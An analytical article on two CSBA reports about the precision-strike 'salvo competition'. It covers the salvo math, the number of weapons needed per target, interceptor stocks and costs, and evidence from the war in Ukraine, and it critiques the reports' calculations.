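# The CSBA reports on precision strike and the "salvo competition"

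## The two reports and what they mean by a salvo competition

A "salvo competition" is a contest between two militaries that both have guided weapons and ways to stop the other's. Mark Gunzinger and Bryan Clark developed the idea in two reports for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington defense think tank that describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. *Sustaining America's Precision Strike Advantage* (2015) examines how American aircraft, ships and submarines could keep hitting targets once an enemy can shoot down or mislead many of their weapons. It leaves defense to later research. *Winning the Salvo Competition* (2016), published eleven months later, covers how to protect American bases and fleets from the same kind of attack.

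Both men were senior fellows at CSBA. Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel and pilot, had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense and had directed the central staff for the Pentagon's strategic review of 2005–2006. Clark, a retired Navy submariner, had been special assistant to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, before he joined CSBA in 2013. They fault most such Pentagon reviews since the Cold War for never seriously examining how many guided weapons, and which kinds, a war would require.

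Gunzinger and Clark conclude that overwhelming an enemy's defenses with more of the existing weapons would cost too much, so the United States needs different weapons and different ways of using them. They leave ground-launched missiles out of the analysis. On defense, they conclude that American forces would run out of interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming missiles or aircraft. Firing several expensive interceptors at each threat may work against a handful of missiles, but not against a large salvo, meaning many weapons that arrive together or in quick succession.

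### What guided weapons changed

A precision-guided munition (PGM) is a bomb, shell or missile that steers itself, or that an operator steers, to a chosen point. The first date from the Second World War. In May 1943 a British patrol bomber dropped a torpedo that homed on the sound of a German submarine and damaged it so badly that it had to surface. But most bombing in that war depended on dropping large numbers of bombs. By the official American estimate, only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet of the aimpoint, the spot they were meant to hit.

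According to CSBA's slides for the launch of the 2015 report, attacking one target in Germany in 1944 took 1,000 bomber sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and 9,000 bombs. In Vietnam in 1970, it took 30 fighter sorties and 176 unguided bombs. In Iraq in 2003, a single bomber with 16 PGMs could attack up to 16 targets. Gunzinger and Clark concede in a footnote that the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because many targets in 1944 were whole industrial complexes, which would take several PGMs even now.

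The United States was late to adopt guided munitions widely, but then did so quickly. They made up fewer than 8 percent of the munitions used in the American air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War and 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 1991 war, F-111 and F-117 crews with laser-guided bombs hit 85 and 80 percent of their targets, respectively, while F-16 and F/A-18 crews with unguided bombs hit 53 and 42 percent.

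Gunzinger and Clark cite an Air Force tally of 1.5 PGMs per target for 2003 and use that ratio in their later calculations. Their own totals for the campaign, about 18,700 PGMs and 9,100 unguided bombs against 19,900 targets, give 0.94 PGMs per target, or 1.4 weapons of all kinds. The 1.5 figure looks more like a count of everything the aircraft dropped. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the change since 1944, but it means their later estimates start from a rough figure.

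Guided weapons let American planners shrink the force. The Pentagon's 1993 force review cited them as part of its case for cutting fighters and bombers, and between 2000 and the 2015 report the Air Force retired nearly a quarter of its fighters and a third of its B-1 bombers. A smaller force can do the same work as long as one or two weapons per target are enough. If a defender raises that number, the United States runs short of aircraft and ships as well as munitions.

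American doctrine divides an attack into six steps, together called the kill chain: find a target, fix its position, track it, target it (decide what to use against it), engage it, and assess the result. A defender can interfere at every step. Active countermeasures work against the attacker's weapons, aircraft or networks. They include surface-to-air missiles, such as the Russian S-300 family, and jammers that block satellite navigation signals. Passive countermeasures make the target harder to find or damage, through camouflage, concrete, burial or constant movement. Decoys appear under both headings in the 2015 report. Although an interceptor keeps a weapon from arriving and a bunker limits the damage from one that does arrive, Gunzinger and Clark combine both effects in one number, the probability of arrival, when they estimate how many weapons a campaign needs.

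### The definition and its neighbors

Gunzinger and Clark define a salvo competition as the "dynamic" between "two militaries that each have PGMs and capabilities to counter one ...". Each side seeks an advantage by improving its attacks while defending against the other's. The United States and Iraq were not in such a competition in 2003, because nearly every American PGM got through.

Salvos are a consequence of the competition rather than part of its definition. Once a defender can shoot down single weapons, an attacker has reason to try to saturate the defense by sending more weapons at once than it can engage. Gunzinger and Clark quote 2014 testimony by Michael Flynn, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that China, Iran and North Korea were practicing near-simultaneous launches from several places for this purpose.

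CSBA uses the term "salvo competition" a little loosely. *Winning the Salvo Competition* (2016) says that earlier salvo competitions were mostly about offense and that today's also have a defensive side, although CSBA's own definition requires both sides to have some means of defense. CSBA's slides go further and require "effective" defenses. CSBA leaves open how well a military must be able to defend itself to count as a competitor.

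A salvo competition differs from an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other, usually in peacetime. Observers can track an arms race through weapons stocks and spending. A salvo competition includes that buildup but continues through the war itself, and a side can gain an advantage without acquiring new missiles. For instance, it can scatter its aircraft over more airfields so that each airfield faces a smaller salvo.

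"Anti-access/area denial" describes the aim of only one side. In *Access Denied*, Walsh (2011) defines anti-access as hindering an opponent's movement into a theater of war and area denial as hindering maneuver inside it. CSBA had been studying the problem for years. In *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*, Krepinevich and Watts (2003) expected future enemies to oppose the movement of American forces because they had seen Iraq lose two wars after letting those forces assemble nearby undisturbed. Missile salvos are one way to do this, and Walsh also lists submarines and cyberattacks. Gunzinger and Clark call salvos a key element of China's approach to anti-access/area denial.

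The reconnaissance-strike complex is an older idea that came from Soviet military theorists. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) describes its three elements as precision munitions, sensors that watch a wide area, and automated command that lets the weapons strike targets almost as soon as the sensors find them. The Soviets worried that American work on such systems would cancel out their investment in tanks and aircraft in Central Europe. Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took up their argument in a 1992 study, which CSBA published in 2002 as *The Military-Technical Revolution*. By then he directed CSBA, whose funding came from foundations, companies, individual donors and government contracts.

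A military can have a reconnaissance-strike complex without a rival, but a salvo competition requires two militaries that can each strike with precision and stop some of the other's attacks. Whether the United States had such a rival yet was less settled than the 2015 report suggests. In that report, Gunzinger and Clark write that China already had a reconnaissance-strike complex able to attack ships beyond the horizon and threaten air bases and ports across the Western Pacific. Only two years earlier, Watts had called long-range precision strike a virtual American monopoly and thought that China still faced formidable barriers.

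Watts draws a distinction that partly reconciles the two accounts. An attacker needs little more than accurate missiles of sufficient range to hit an airfield or a port. Hitting a moving ship or a mobile launcher also requires a battle network (the linked sensors, communications and command posts that direct weapons to their targets) that works in close to real time. American forces had virtually no success against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, even after the launchers had revealed their positions by firing. On the evidence of those years, the threat to American bases was better established than the threat to aircraft carriers at sea.

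### Offense, defense and Hughes's equation

Whether a salvo competition favors the attacker or the defender depends on the offense-defense balance. Scholars of international relations use this term for how easy or cheap it is to attack, compared with defending, at a given state of technology. Precision guidance can shift the balance either way, since it helps missiles find airfields and interceptors find missiles. One way to measure the balance is the cost exchange, which compares what a defender spends to stop an attack with what the attacker spends to make it. "Offense" and "defense" here refer to the exchange of weapons, not to who started the war. For example, interceptors defend an air base whose bombers carry out attacks, and those attacks may be in defense of an ally.

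For the exchange itself, naval analysts have a simple tool that owes nothing to CSBA. Wayne Hughes, a retired Navy captain at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, introduced it in a book in 1986 and developed it in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). Older equations described gun battles, in which ships wear each other down shot by shot. Missiles come in pulses, and a defender can shoot some of them down, so Hughes subtracts before he divides:

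ships disabled = (attacking missiles that would hit − missiles the defenders can stop) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

*The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) writes this as ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁. Force A has A ships, each of which fires α well-aimed missiles. Force B has B ships, each of which can stop b₃ missiles and absorb b₁ hits before it is out of action. ΔB is the number of B's ships put out of action, so it cannot fall below zero or exceed B. Sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as putting it out of action.

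Suppose a fleet has ten ships that can each stop three missiles, and that two hits disable a ship. The fleet can stop all of a 30-missile salvo. A salvo of 40 gets 10 missiles through and disables five ships, and a salvo of 50 gets 20 through and disables all ten. Increasing the salvo by two-thirds, from 30 to 50, therefore raises the number of ships disabled from none to ten.

Timing matters as much as quantity. Sixty missiles in two separate salvos of 30 do no damage, if the defenders can recover in between, whereas the same sixty together score 30 hits. (The basic equation has no term for the magazine, the stock of weapons a ship can fire before it must reload. Two failed salvos would still have emptied much of it, and that is the problem at the center of the 2016 report.)

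Striking first can matter more than either. Hughes illustrates this with the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, in which one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers meet two and strike first, they disable both and lose none. If the two strike first, they disable two of the three and then outnumber the one that remains. If both sides strike at once, the larger force wins but loses two of its three ships. Under the old gunnery equations, it would have lost about three-quarters of one. By the Battle of the Marianas in June 1944, American fighters and antiaircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes has to subtract for defense to match the outcome.

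He concludes from such cases that as striking power outgrows the ability to survive hits, results grow more unstable, meaning that the stronger side may well lose. He also finds that numbers are the most dependable advantage. A fleet with twice as many ships matches an enemy whose ships are twice as good in striking power, defense and toughness.

Wills (2022) describes Hughes's equations as a standard method for understanding cruise missile combat, but Hughes meant them for exploring a problem rather than forecasting. He cites work by T. R. Beall showing that a simple model can reproduce past naval battles if the analyst enters what actually happened, and that no model, however detailed, can predict a battle whose inputs nobody knows.

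The sharp threshold also comes partly from his assumption that a defense stops every well-aimed missile up to its limit and none beyond it. Real defenses miss some missiles below that limit. If each of the fleet's 30 attempted interceptions has a 90 percent chance of working, a salvo of 30 scores three hits on average, and the chance that nothing gets through is only about 4 percent. Damage still climbs much faster past 30, but smaller salvos can also do some. Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* compares the equation with a version that includes chance. It finds that the two give similar average numbers of surviving ships, but that the average alone can badly mislead about how likely each outcome is.

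Gunzinger and Clark reason from probabilities and costs instead. They assume every weapon has the same chance of reaching its target and use that to calculate how many weapons, flights and dollars a campaign would need. The table compares the two approaches, with a defense that can stop 30 missiles for one and a constant 50 percent chance of arrival for the other.

| Missiles in the salvo | Hits if the defense stops 30 | Share that arrives | Hits at a constant 50 percent |
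|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 25% | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 50% | 30 |
| 90 | 60 | 67% | 45 |

If a defense has a threshold, the probability that a weapon arrives depends on the size of the salvo, so no single value can describe the defense. Gunzinger and Clark know that saturation matters, and they propose, for example, sending cheap weapons and decoys ahead of the main attack to use up the enemy's defenses. But an estimate that uses a constant probability leaves out saturation, so it can make small salvos look more useful, and large, well-timed ones more wasteful, than they are.

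## Attack: how many weapons it takes to get past defenses

Gunzinger and Clark argue that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are fielding defenses that can stop individual weapons, so the one or two per target that the United States used in recent wars will no longer be enough. An attacker will have to launch several at each aimpoint to be confident of hitting it. The United States doesn't have enough aircraft to deliver that many short-range weapons, or enough money to buy that many long-range ones. Most of this argument depends on how fast the required number grows as each weapon becomes less likely to reach its target.

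### From one weapon to five

Suppose each weapon has a probability p of arriving. If an attacker sends n weapons at one aimpoint, the chance that none arrives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Gunzinger and Clark want 95 percent confidence that at least one does, so that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At a 50 percent probability of arrival, the formula gives 4.3, which rounds up to five weapons. Gunzinger and Clark do not print the formula, but it reproduces their totals. They multiply five weapons per aimpoint by 1.5, the ratio of PGMs to targets in Iraq in 2003, and get 750 weapons for 100 aimpoints, compared with 150 if every weapon arrives. For the 19,900 targets of the 2003 campaign, they get 149,250 weapons.

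| Probability of arrival | Weapons per aimpoint | 100 aimpoints, × 1.5 | 19,900 aimpoints, × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 150 | 29,850 |
| 90% | 2 | 300 | 59,700 |
| 70% | 3 | 450 | 89,550 |
| 50% | 5 | 750 | 149,250 |
| 30% | 9 | 1,350 | 268,650 |

Each aimpoint needs one more weapon when the chance of a weapon arriving falls from 90 to 70 percent, and four more when it falls from 50 to 30 percent. A weapon that arrives 90 percent of the time can therefore cost two and a half times as much as one that arrives half the time and be at least as good a buy. Gunzinger and Clark accordingly recommend stealthier weapons, weapons that carry their own jammers, and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

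Two campaigns the size of the 2003 Iraq campaign would take 298,500 weapons if 50 percent of them got past defenses. The Pentagon bought about 317,000 between 2001 and 2014 and had already used many of them. A war with China could also involve far more targets, since China is about 22 times the size of Iraq.

### What the number assumes

The 50 percent arrival rate is an assumption. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that at a 2015 press briefing, Gunzinger and Clark said they expected arrival rates to fall below 50 percent and the number of munitions per target to "at least double". A 50 percent rate can imply either a doubling or a fivefold increase, depending on whether the goal is to average one hit per aimpoint or to hit nearly every aimpoint. Two weapons at each of 100 aimpoints produce 100 hits on average but leave about 25 aimpoints untouched, while five at each leave about three.

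An attacker who can check the results before firing again needs far fewer than five weapons per aimpoint. If planners send one weapon, check, and send another only where the first failed, they use two per aimpoint on average. With the 1.5 ratio, the 2003 target list would then take about 60,000 weapons instead of 149,250. This would not work if the target is a missile launcher about to drive away or if nobody can see the damage. But many targets are runways and buildings, and CSBA spreads its sample campaign over 30 days, so the fivefold figure fits that campaign much less well than it would fit a single simultaneous strike.

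The ratio of 1.5 is also doubtful. A note in the 2015 report assumes that one weapon per aimpoint is enough when every weapon arrives, which would make the totals 500 and 99,500. The ratio may instead mean that half the aimpoints need two hits. In that case the formula has to change, because eight weapons, not ten, are enough for 95 percent confidence that two will arrive. The average is then 6.5 weapons per aimpoint, or 650 for the hundred aimpoints. On either reading, 750 is too high.

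The war in Ukraine provides measured interception rates, though for Russian weapons against Ukrainian defenses. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's missile interception rate slides lower* (2026) puts the average monthly rate for missiles since October 2022 at 60 percent, so about 40 percent got through, which is close to the assumption. But rates vary enormously, as the table below shows. The figures for Shaheds, cheap drones that fly into their targets and explode, come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The cruise missile figures come from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) for April and from Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, for July. The last row uses The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

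| Russian weapon, 2026 | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Weapons per aimpoint for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shahed, October | 89% | 11% | 26 |
| Jet-powered Shahed, October | 66% | 34% | 8 |
| Cruise missile, April | 89% | 11% | 26 |
| Cruise missile, July | 68% | 32% | 8 |
| Ballistic or hypersonic missile, September–November | 8% | 92% | 2 |

The last column overstates the attacker's success because it counts every weapon that escaped interception as a hit, though some miss or fail. The ballistic figure is also uncertain. Ukraine's air force counted 26 interceptions but did not publish the number of launches, so the total of 331 is an outside research group's estimate. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a ballistic interception rate of 10.2 percent for 2026, while Welsch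 gives 28 percent for July alone. Even so, a planner who used 50 percent for all these weapons would send far too few propeller drones and too many ballistic missiles.

The cruise missile rows show a deeper problem with the formula, which treats each weapon's fate as independent when losses in practice have common causes. Ukraine shot down only about one missile in three in January 2026, which the Kyiv Post (2026) attributed to ammunition shortages in its air defense units. Three months later it was stopping 89 percent of cruise missiles. Suppose an attacker does not know how well the defense will perform, and the probability of arrival is equally likely to be 30 or 70 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but five weapons now give 91.5 percent confidence that at least one will arrive, instead of 97 percent. If the probability of arrival is 30 percent, they give 83 percent confidence.

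Jamming is a clearer case of the same difficulty. It affects every weapon that uses the same guidance, so firing more of them is a poor solution. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by GPS, hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, it hit 6 percent of the time. By the formula, the number of shells needed per target rose from three to 49.

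### Why more of the same weapons would not do

The obvious response, which Gunzinger and Clark call "precision plus mass," is to keep the existing weapons and launch more of them. Most of those were direct attack weapons, which fly no more than 50 nautical miles (about 58 miles). They made up 304,750, or 96 percent, of the weapons bought in 2001–2014, according to CSBA's slides. The rest were 7,100 short-range and 5,150 long-range standoff weapons. A direct attack weapon cost $55,500 on average, while a long-range standoff weapon, able to fly more than 400 nautical miles (about 460 miles), cost nearly $1.1 million.

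The main obstacle to direct attack is delivering the weapons, not paying for them. At $55,500 each, 149,250 of them would cost $8.3 billion, about four years of the Pentagon's average spending on PGMs at the time. But an aircraft has to carry them to within 50 nautical miles of a defended target. Gunzinger and Clark thought that by 2024 only the 20 B-2 bombers would have the range and stealth to do this deep inside enemy territory. According to CSBA's slides, a 30-day campaign would need 128 such bombers. The Air Force planned to buy up to 100 more, which would have given it about 105 ready for operations. The 2015 report is slightly more optimistic than the slides and suggests that this might be enough for one campaign at 50 percent. But it also says that even stealth bombers might not survive so close to the defenses.

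The slides' estimate that the campaign would take 86,000 sorties, five times the 2003 number, is badly off. It works out to 1.7 weapons per sortie, roughly a fighter's load, but a note in the report says the estimate assumes only bombers are used. At the report's rate of about 0.6 sorties per bomber per day, 128 bombers would fly some 2,300 sorties in a month, carrying about 65 weapons on each. There would still be a shortage of bombers after this correction.

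Long-range missiles keep aircraft away from defenses but cost far more. Gunzinger and Clark estimate that an all-standoff campaign against the 2003 target list would cost $22 billion if every missile arrived. They say they assumed 1.5 missiles per aimpoint, but $22 billion buys 19,900 missiles at $1.1 million each, or one per aimpoint. The stated ratio gives about $33 billion, so the error understates their case. At 50 percent arrival, the cost reaches $164 billion. The missiles are also bulky. The slides call for more than 500 bomber-sized aircraft, which is consistent with 16 missiles per aircraft and 50 percent arrival, and the Air Force had 96 bombers available for combat. Ships carry 12 to 154 strike weapons each and need days or weeks to return to port and reload.

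Factories could not quickly make up the difference either. One manufacturer told Gunzinger and Clark that it could soon raise output of a direct attack weapon by about 35 percent, but doubling it would take at least ten months. Another could double production of a standoff weapon within a month, but its suppliers might need a year and a half to catch up. A war would therefore begin with the weapons already in storage. At five per aimpoint, all the standoff weapons bought in those fourteen years would have covered 2,450 aimpoints, an eighth of the 2003 list.

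### Weapons with a range of 100 to 400 nautical miles

Gunzinger and Clark mainly propose a weapon that flies far enough to protect the aircraft launching it but is small enough to carry in quantity. They see a "sweet spot" at ranges between 100 and 400 nautical miles. They argue that a stealth aircraft firing from 100 miles away can avoid most point defenses, the missiles and guns that protect a particular site. Extra range adds little cost at first, because wings or a small engine greatly extend the reach of a bomb built for destructive power. Beyond about 400 miles, the weapon is in effect a small pilotless aircraft, and its size and cost rise steadily with range.

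The evidence for this is thin. CSBA based its weight and cost curves on at most nine existing weapons, and only one, the JASSM cruise missile, falls within the band. It cost $736,000, about 13 times as much as the average direct attack weapon. At 1.5 per aimpoint, JASSMs for the 2003 target list would cost $22 billion, a third less than long-range missiles but still expensive. The larger saving would have to come from fitting engines to inexpensive bombs. Folding wings extend the glide range of a JDAM, a bomb with a GPS tail kit, from 13 to 45 nautical miles, which is still too short. A small jet engine extended the range of another glide weapon, the JSOW, from 65 to 250 nautical miles, but the Pentagon ended that program. Gunzinger and Clark give no price for any of the converted weapons.

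Distance also gives the target time to leave. A cruise missile takes about 18 minutes to cover 150 nautical miles, and many radars and missile launchers can move in ten. Radio updates or a seeker in the missile's nose can correct for this, but radio updates can be jammed and a seeker makes the missile more expensive. Gunzinger and Clark also suggest a missile that flies at six times the speed of sound and covers 400 nautical miles in about six minutes. Ukrainian figures for October 2026 offer some support for paying for speed. Russia's jet-powered drones got through about three times as often as its propeller-driven ones.

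Russia has also tried cheaper missiles. Its air-launched Banderol costs a fifth as much as a standard Russian cruise missile, according to Welsch, and Ukraine shot down more than 80 percent of them in the first days of August 2026. If 20 percent get through, compared with 32 percent of ordinary cruise missiles in July, each arrival still costs only about a third as much. Leaving aside differences in warheads, the Banderol would lose this advantage only if its arrival rate fell to around 6 percent. The United States has turned to cheaper missiles too. In August 2025 the State Department approved the sale to Ukraine of 3,350 Extended Range Attack Munitions, small air-launched missiles with a reported range of 150 to 280 miles, for an estimated $825 million. That is about $246,000 each, a third of the JASSM's cost in the 2015 report.

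### Exhausting the defense first

Gunzinger and Clark use "tunneling" to mean opening an attack with decoys and cheap bombs so that the defender fires its ready interceptors. Better weapons then have a clear path for the seconds or minutes it takes the defender to reload. If a defense can stop 30 weapons, an attacker who wants 20 JASSMs to arrive could launch 50, for $36.8 million. Sending 30 Small Diameter Bombs at $50,000 each and then 20 JASSMs would cost $16.2 million. Replacing the bombs with 30 of the Air Force's MALD decoys, which can imitate aircraft and cost $379,000 each, would raise the price to $26.1 million.

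A constant probability of arrival cannot represent this kind of gain. The gain also depends on the defender being unable to tell a cheap weapon from an expensive one, or having to shoot at both. Using Small Diameter Bombs also fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. They glide about 40 nautical miles, so unless they get engines, the aircraft that drop them must enter the zone that the longer-range weapons are supposed to keep them out of. CSBA's slides assign the job to stealth aircraft.

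Russia has used a version of the method on a larger scale than the 2015 report anticipated. CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes* describes one attack of more than 800 munitions, mostly Shaheds with a few cruise and ballistic missiles, in coordinated waves. In December 2025 Russia launched an average of 166 drones a night, by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count. Russia planned to build 60,000 long-range strike drones and another 50,000 decoys in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop*. Decoys also make interception rates harder to interpret, because shooting one down counts as a success but uses up the defender's ammunition.

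By Welsch's figures for July 2026, drones were 93 percent of the long-range weapons launched but accounted for only 28 percent of the explosive that got through. Missiles did most of the damage. Ballistic missiles were getting through mainly because Ukraine had run short of Patriot interceptors, and much of its drone defense relies on other means, such as mobile gun teams, jamming and interceptor drones, so the drones did not necessarily open the way for the missiles. Attacks can also exhaust defenses over months. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* finds that Russia went from occasional large strikes to sustained saturation, with as little as two days between major salvos. Gunzinger and Clark had in mind a gap of minutes while defenders reload, but the Ukrainian record is better evidence of what happens when defenders run out of interceptors.

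### Weapons that share their targets

The last remedy is meant to reduce the waste in the original calculation. If planners assign five weapons to each of 100 aimpoints and half arrive, about 250 weapons reach aimpoints that needed only 100. Some aimpoints get four or five hits and a few get none. Gunzinger and Clark want weapons that signal to one another which have been lost, so that the remaining ones can switch to uncovered aimpoints. They show the saving on a chart but do not explain how they calculated it.

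An independent calculation, not CSBA's, gives a rough estimate of the advantage of letting weapons share targets. It assumes 100 aimpoints and a 50 percent chance that each weapon arrives. If any surviving weapon can go to any aimpoint, the salvo succeeds whenever at least 100 weapons survive, and about 225 weapons make that 95 percent likely. With 500 preassigned weapons, five per aimpoint, each aimpoint has a 96.9 percent chance of being hit, but the chance that all 100 are hit is only about 4 percent (0.969 to the 100th power). Matching the sharing salvo would take 11 preassigned weapons per aimpoint, or 1,100 in all. The gap is smaller if the attacker can accept a few misses. On average, 200 sharing weapons hit about 97 aimpoints, the same as 500 preassigned ones.

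These are upper limits. Reaching them requires each loss to come early enough for another weapon to detect it, and that weapon to have enough fuel to change course. A point defense that destroys a missile in its last few seconds leaves no time for a substitute. Sharing is also more sensitive than preassignment to losses with a common cause. If the arrival rate turns out to be 30 percent, 225 weapons produce about 68 hits, 32 short of 100, however well they coordinate.

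Communication is the other weak point. In 2015, JASSM and Tomahawk missiles could already receive new instructions in flight, but the instructions came from human controllers over links that an enemy could jam. Gunzinger and Clark therefore want the weapons to coordinate without an operator, which would leave part of the choice of target to software. The weapons would still need links to communicate with one another.

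The Air Force Research Laboratory tried this in a program called Golden Horde, with modified Small Diameter Bombs that chose among plays written in advance. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs exchanged information, but a software fault kept them from steering to the targets they had selected. In May 2021, six bombs from two F-16s communicated with one another and with a ground station, and some of them switched to a new target in flight. The Air Force then moved the work into simulation. Nobody shot at the bombs in the flight tests, so the tests did not show whether the bombs could make up for losses.

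## Defense: interceptor stocks, costs and shorter-range alternatives

Because interceptors can miss, a ship or battery fires more than one at each incoming missile, so it can stop far fewer missiles than it has interceptors. Gunzinger and Clark argue that the United States made this problem worse by buying large, expensive interceptors and planning to fire them first.

The Navy defends its ships in layers. Long-range SM-2 and SM-6 missiles engage threats 50 to more than 100 nautical miles away. The Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile (ESSM) engages them at 10 to 30 miles, and small missiles and rapid-fire guns engage them at about five. Ships use jamming only as a last resort. Against a large salvo, this order uses up the scarcest interceptors first, and crews could not reload the launch cells at sea.

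American bases were less well protected. The Army had bought Patriot and THAAD, a system that destroys ballistic missiles late in their flight, but had very little that could stop cruise missiles. The Air Force considered defending its bases the Army's job.

### How many missiles empty a destroyer

To show how quickly a ship can run out of interceptors, Gunzinger and Clark imagine a destroyer with an SM-6, costing about $3.7 million, in each of its 96 launch cells. Each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying a cruise missile, and the crew wants 90 percent confidence of stopping each missile. They conclude that 32 cruise missiles, costing less than $100 million in total, would use up the ship's interceptors, which cost more than $300 million.

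These numbers are inconsistent. Two interceptors stop a missile 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3²), so 96 interceptors are enough for 48 missiles. The figure of 32 missiles implies three interceptors for each, which would stop 97 percent. At $3 million apiece, 48 missiles cost $144 million, so the defender still spends more than the attacker, but about two and a half times as much rather than almost four.

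A real destroyer also carries a mixture of interceptors. A note in the 2016 report gives a typical load of 34 SM-6s, 32 SM-2s, 32 ESSMs and six SM-3s, which intercept ballistic missiles. Without the SM-3s, that is 98 interceptors worth roughly $220 million. Fired in pairs, they could engage 49 cruise missiles, assuming all three types work equally well. The defender would spend one and a half times as much as an attacker using $3 million supersonic missiles, and more than four times as much as one using $1 million subsonic missiles.

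About 50 missiles can still use up all the interceptors on a $2 billion ship, and the missiles usually cost less than the interceptors. If the ship intercepted 91 percent of them, about four of the 48 missiles would also get through before the interceptors ran out.

In CSBA's THAAD example, a defender spends $30 million on two $15 million interceptors to stop a Chinese DF-21 that costs about $15 million. Defenders normally fire at least two interceptors at each ballistic missile. The DF-21 price is an extrapolation from that of the Pershing II, a retired American missile, so the two-to-one ratio is only approximate.

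### Defending at 10 to 30 nautical miles

Gunzinger and Clark want most of the defense to take place at ranges of 10 to 30 nautical miles. One launch cell holds four ESSMs or a single SM-2 or SM-6, and an ESSM costs about a third as much as an SM-6. Ships and bases would also use guided hypervelocity rounds, which would cost $25,000 to $50,000 each. Ordinary guns could fire them, as could railguns, which use magnetic fields instead of propellant. Lasers, high-power microwaves (which damage a missile's electronics) and jamming could cost less than $100 per engagement.

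The lower limit lets one ship protect another. If ships stay five miles apart and must stop a missile at least five miles from its target, the defending ship needs a range of at least ten miles. The upper limit reflects what the newer weapons can do, because beams spread with distance and a gun round can barely follow a missile that maneuvers while the round is in flight.

Ships would reserve their SM-6s mainly for aircraft. A Chinese H-6K bomber can carry six cruise missiles, so shooting it down before it fires saves a dozen interceptors if the ship would otherwise have fired two at each missile. But some of those missiles can fly more than 1,000 nautical miles, and the 2016 report's charts show the SM-6 reaching 150, so this part of the plan helps only against aircraft that have to come much closer.

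### Dispersal, clusters and concrete

A defender can also make each salvo smaller. Gunzinger and Clark recommend basing some forces beyond the range of most enemy missiles, although this would reduce the number of flights per day. Forces that must stay closer would spread over many airfields and move often, since an enemy can take several days to plan a deliberate strike. Shelters and buried fuel tanks would force the attacker to use expensive penetrating warheads instead of cluster munitions, and decoys would draw some of the remaining weapons away from real targets.

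If a defender spreads both its aircraft and its interceptors among several bases, just as many missiles can get through, by Hughes's subtraction. Suppose 60 missiles attack a base that can stop 30, so 30 get through. If the defender divides the aircraft and interceptors equally among three bases, and the attacker divides the salvo equally, ten missiles get through at each base and the total is still 30. The defender gains if the attacker wastes missiles on empty airfields, or has to hit more runways and fuel tanks to do the same damage.

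Clustering bases is meant to stop an attacker from overwhelming one base's small share of interceptors. If the bases are close enough together, the same interceptors can protect all of them. But sharing interceptors this way conflicts with the preference for shorter-range weapons. In the 2016 report's sketch of a cluster in the Philippines, an older Patriot missile, the PAC-2, reaches about 85 nautical miles, an ESSM about 30 and the newer PAC-3 MSE about 20. Gunzinger and Clark thought clusters more practical in Eastern Europe and the Persian Gulf than in the Western Pacific, where suitable airfields are farther apart.

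### The ship and Guam case studies

Gunzinger and Clark test their proposal on a destroyer, a carrier group and the island of Guam. They count "engagements," meaning one interceptor or gun round fired, or one attempt with a laser, jammer or microwave weapon, whether or not it succeeds. For the costs in the table, they assume that every weapon succeeds 60 percent of the time, and they leave out the price of lasers, guns and other launchers.

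| Case | Existing approach | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements, one destroyer | about 160 | 342 |
| Engagements, carrier group | 512 | 1,784 |
| Engagements, Guam, in two minutes | 96 | 393 |
| Cost to stop an anti-ship cruise missile | $7 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost to stop an anti-ship ballistic missile | $36 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost to stop a cruise missile at Guam | $4.7 million | $4.5 million |
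| Cost to stop a ballistic missile at Guam | $35 million | $10 million |

For the destroyer, they fill half the SM-2 cells with ESSMs and add gun rounds, a 400-kilowatt laser and a microwave weapon. At their stated rates, the 342 engagements are 138 missiles, 40 gun rounds, 20 laser shots, and 72 attempts each by the jammer and the microwave weapon. The existing ship has about 95 missiles and the same planned jammer. Changing the missiles alone would raise the existing ship's total by about a quarter. The rest of the increase depends on weapons that the Navy did not yet have.

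Replacing SM-2s with ESSMs saves space but no money, since the 2016 report prices an SM-2 at $1.37 million and an ESSM at $1.43 million. The $1.5 million estimate for intercepting anti-ship ballistic missiles is harder to justify, because Gunzinger and Clark include ESSMs in it but say elsewhere that these warheads move too fast for ESSMs to stop.

The improvement given for the carrier group is also too large. One cruiser and four destroyers with about 160 engagements each would already have 800, so the figure of 512 evidently leaves out their jammers, which the proposed total includes. Counting jammers in both totals raises the starting figure to roughly 870 engagements, so the proposed 1,784 is about twice as many, not three and a half times.

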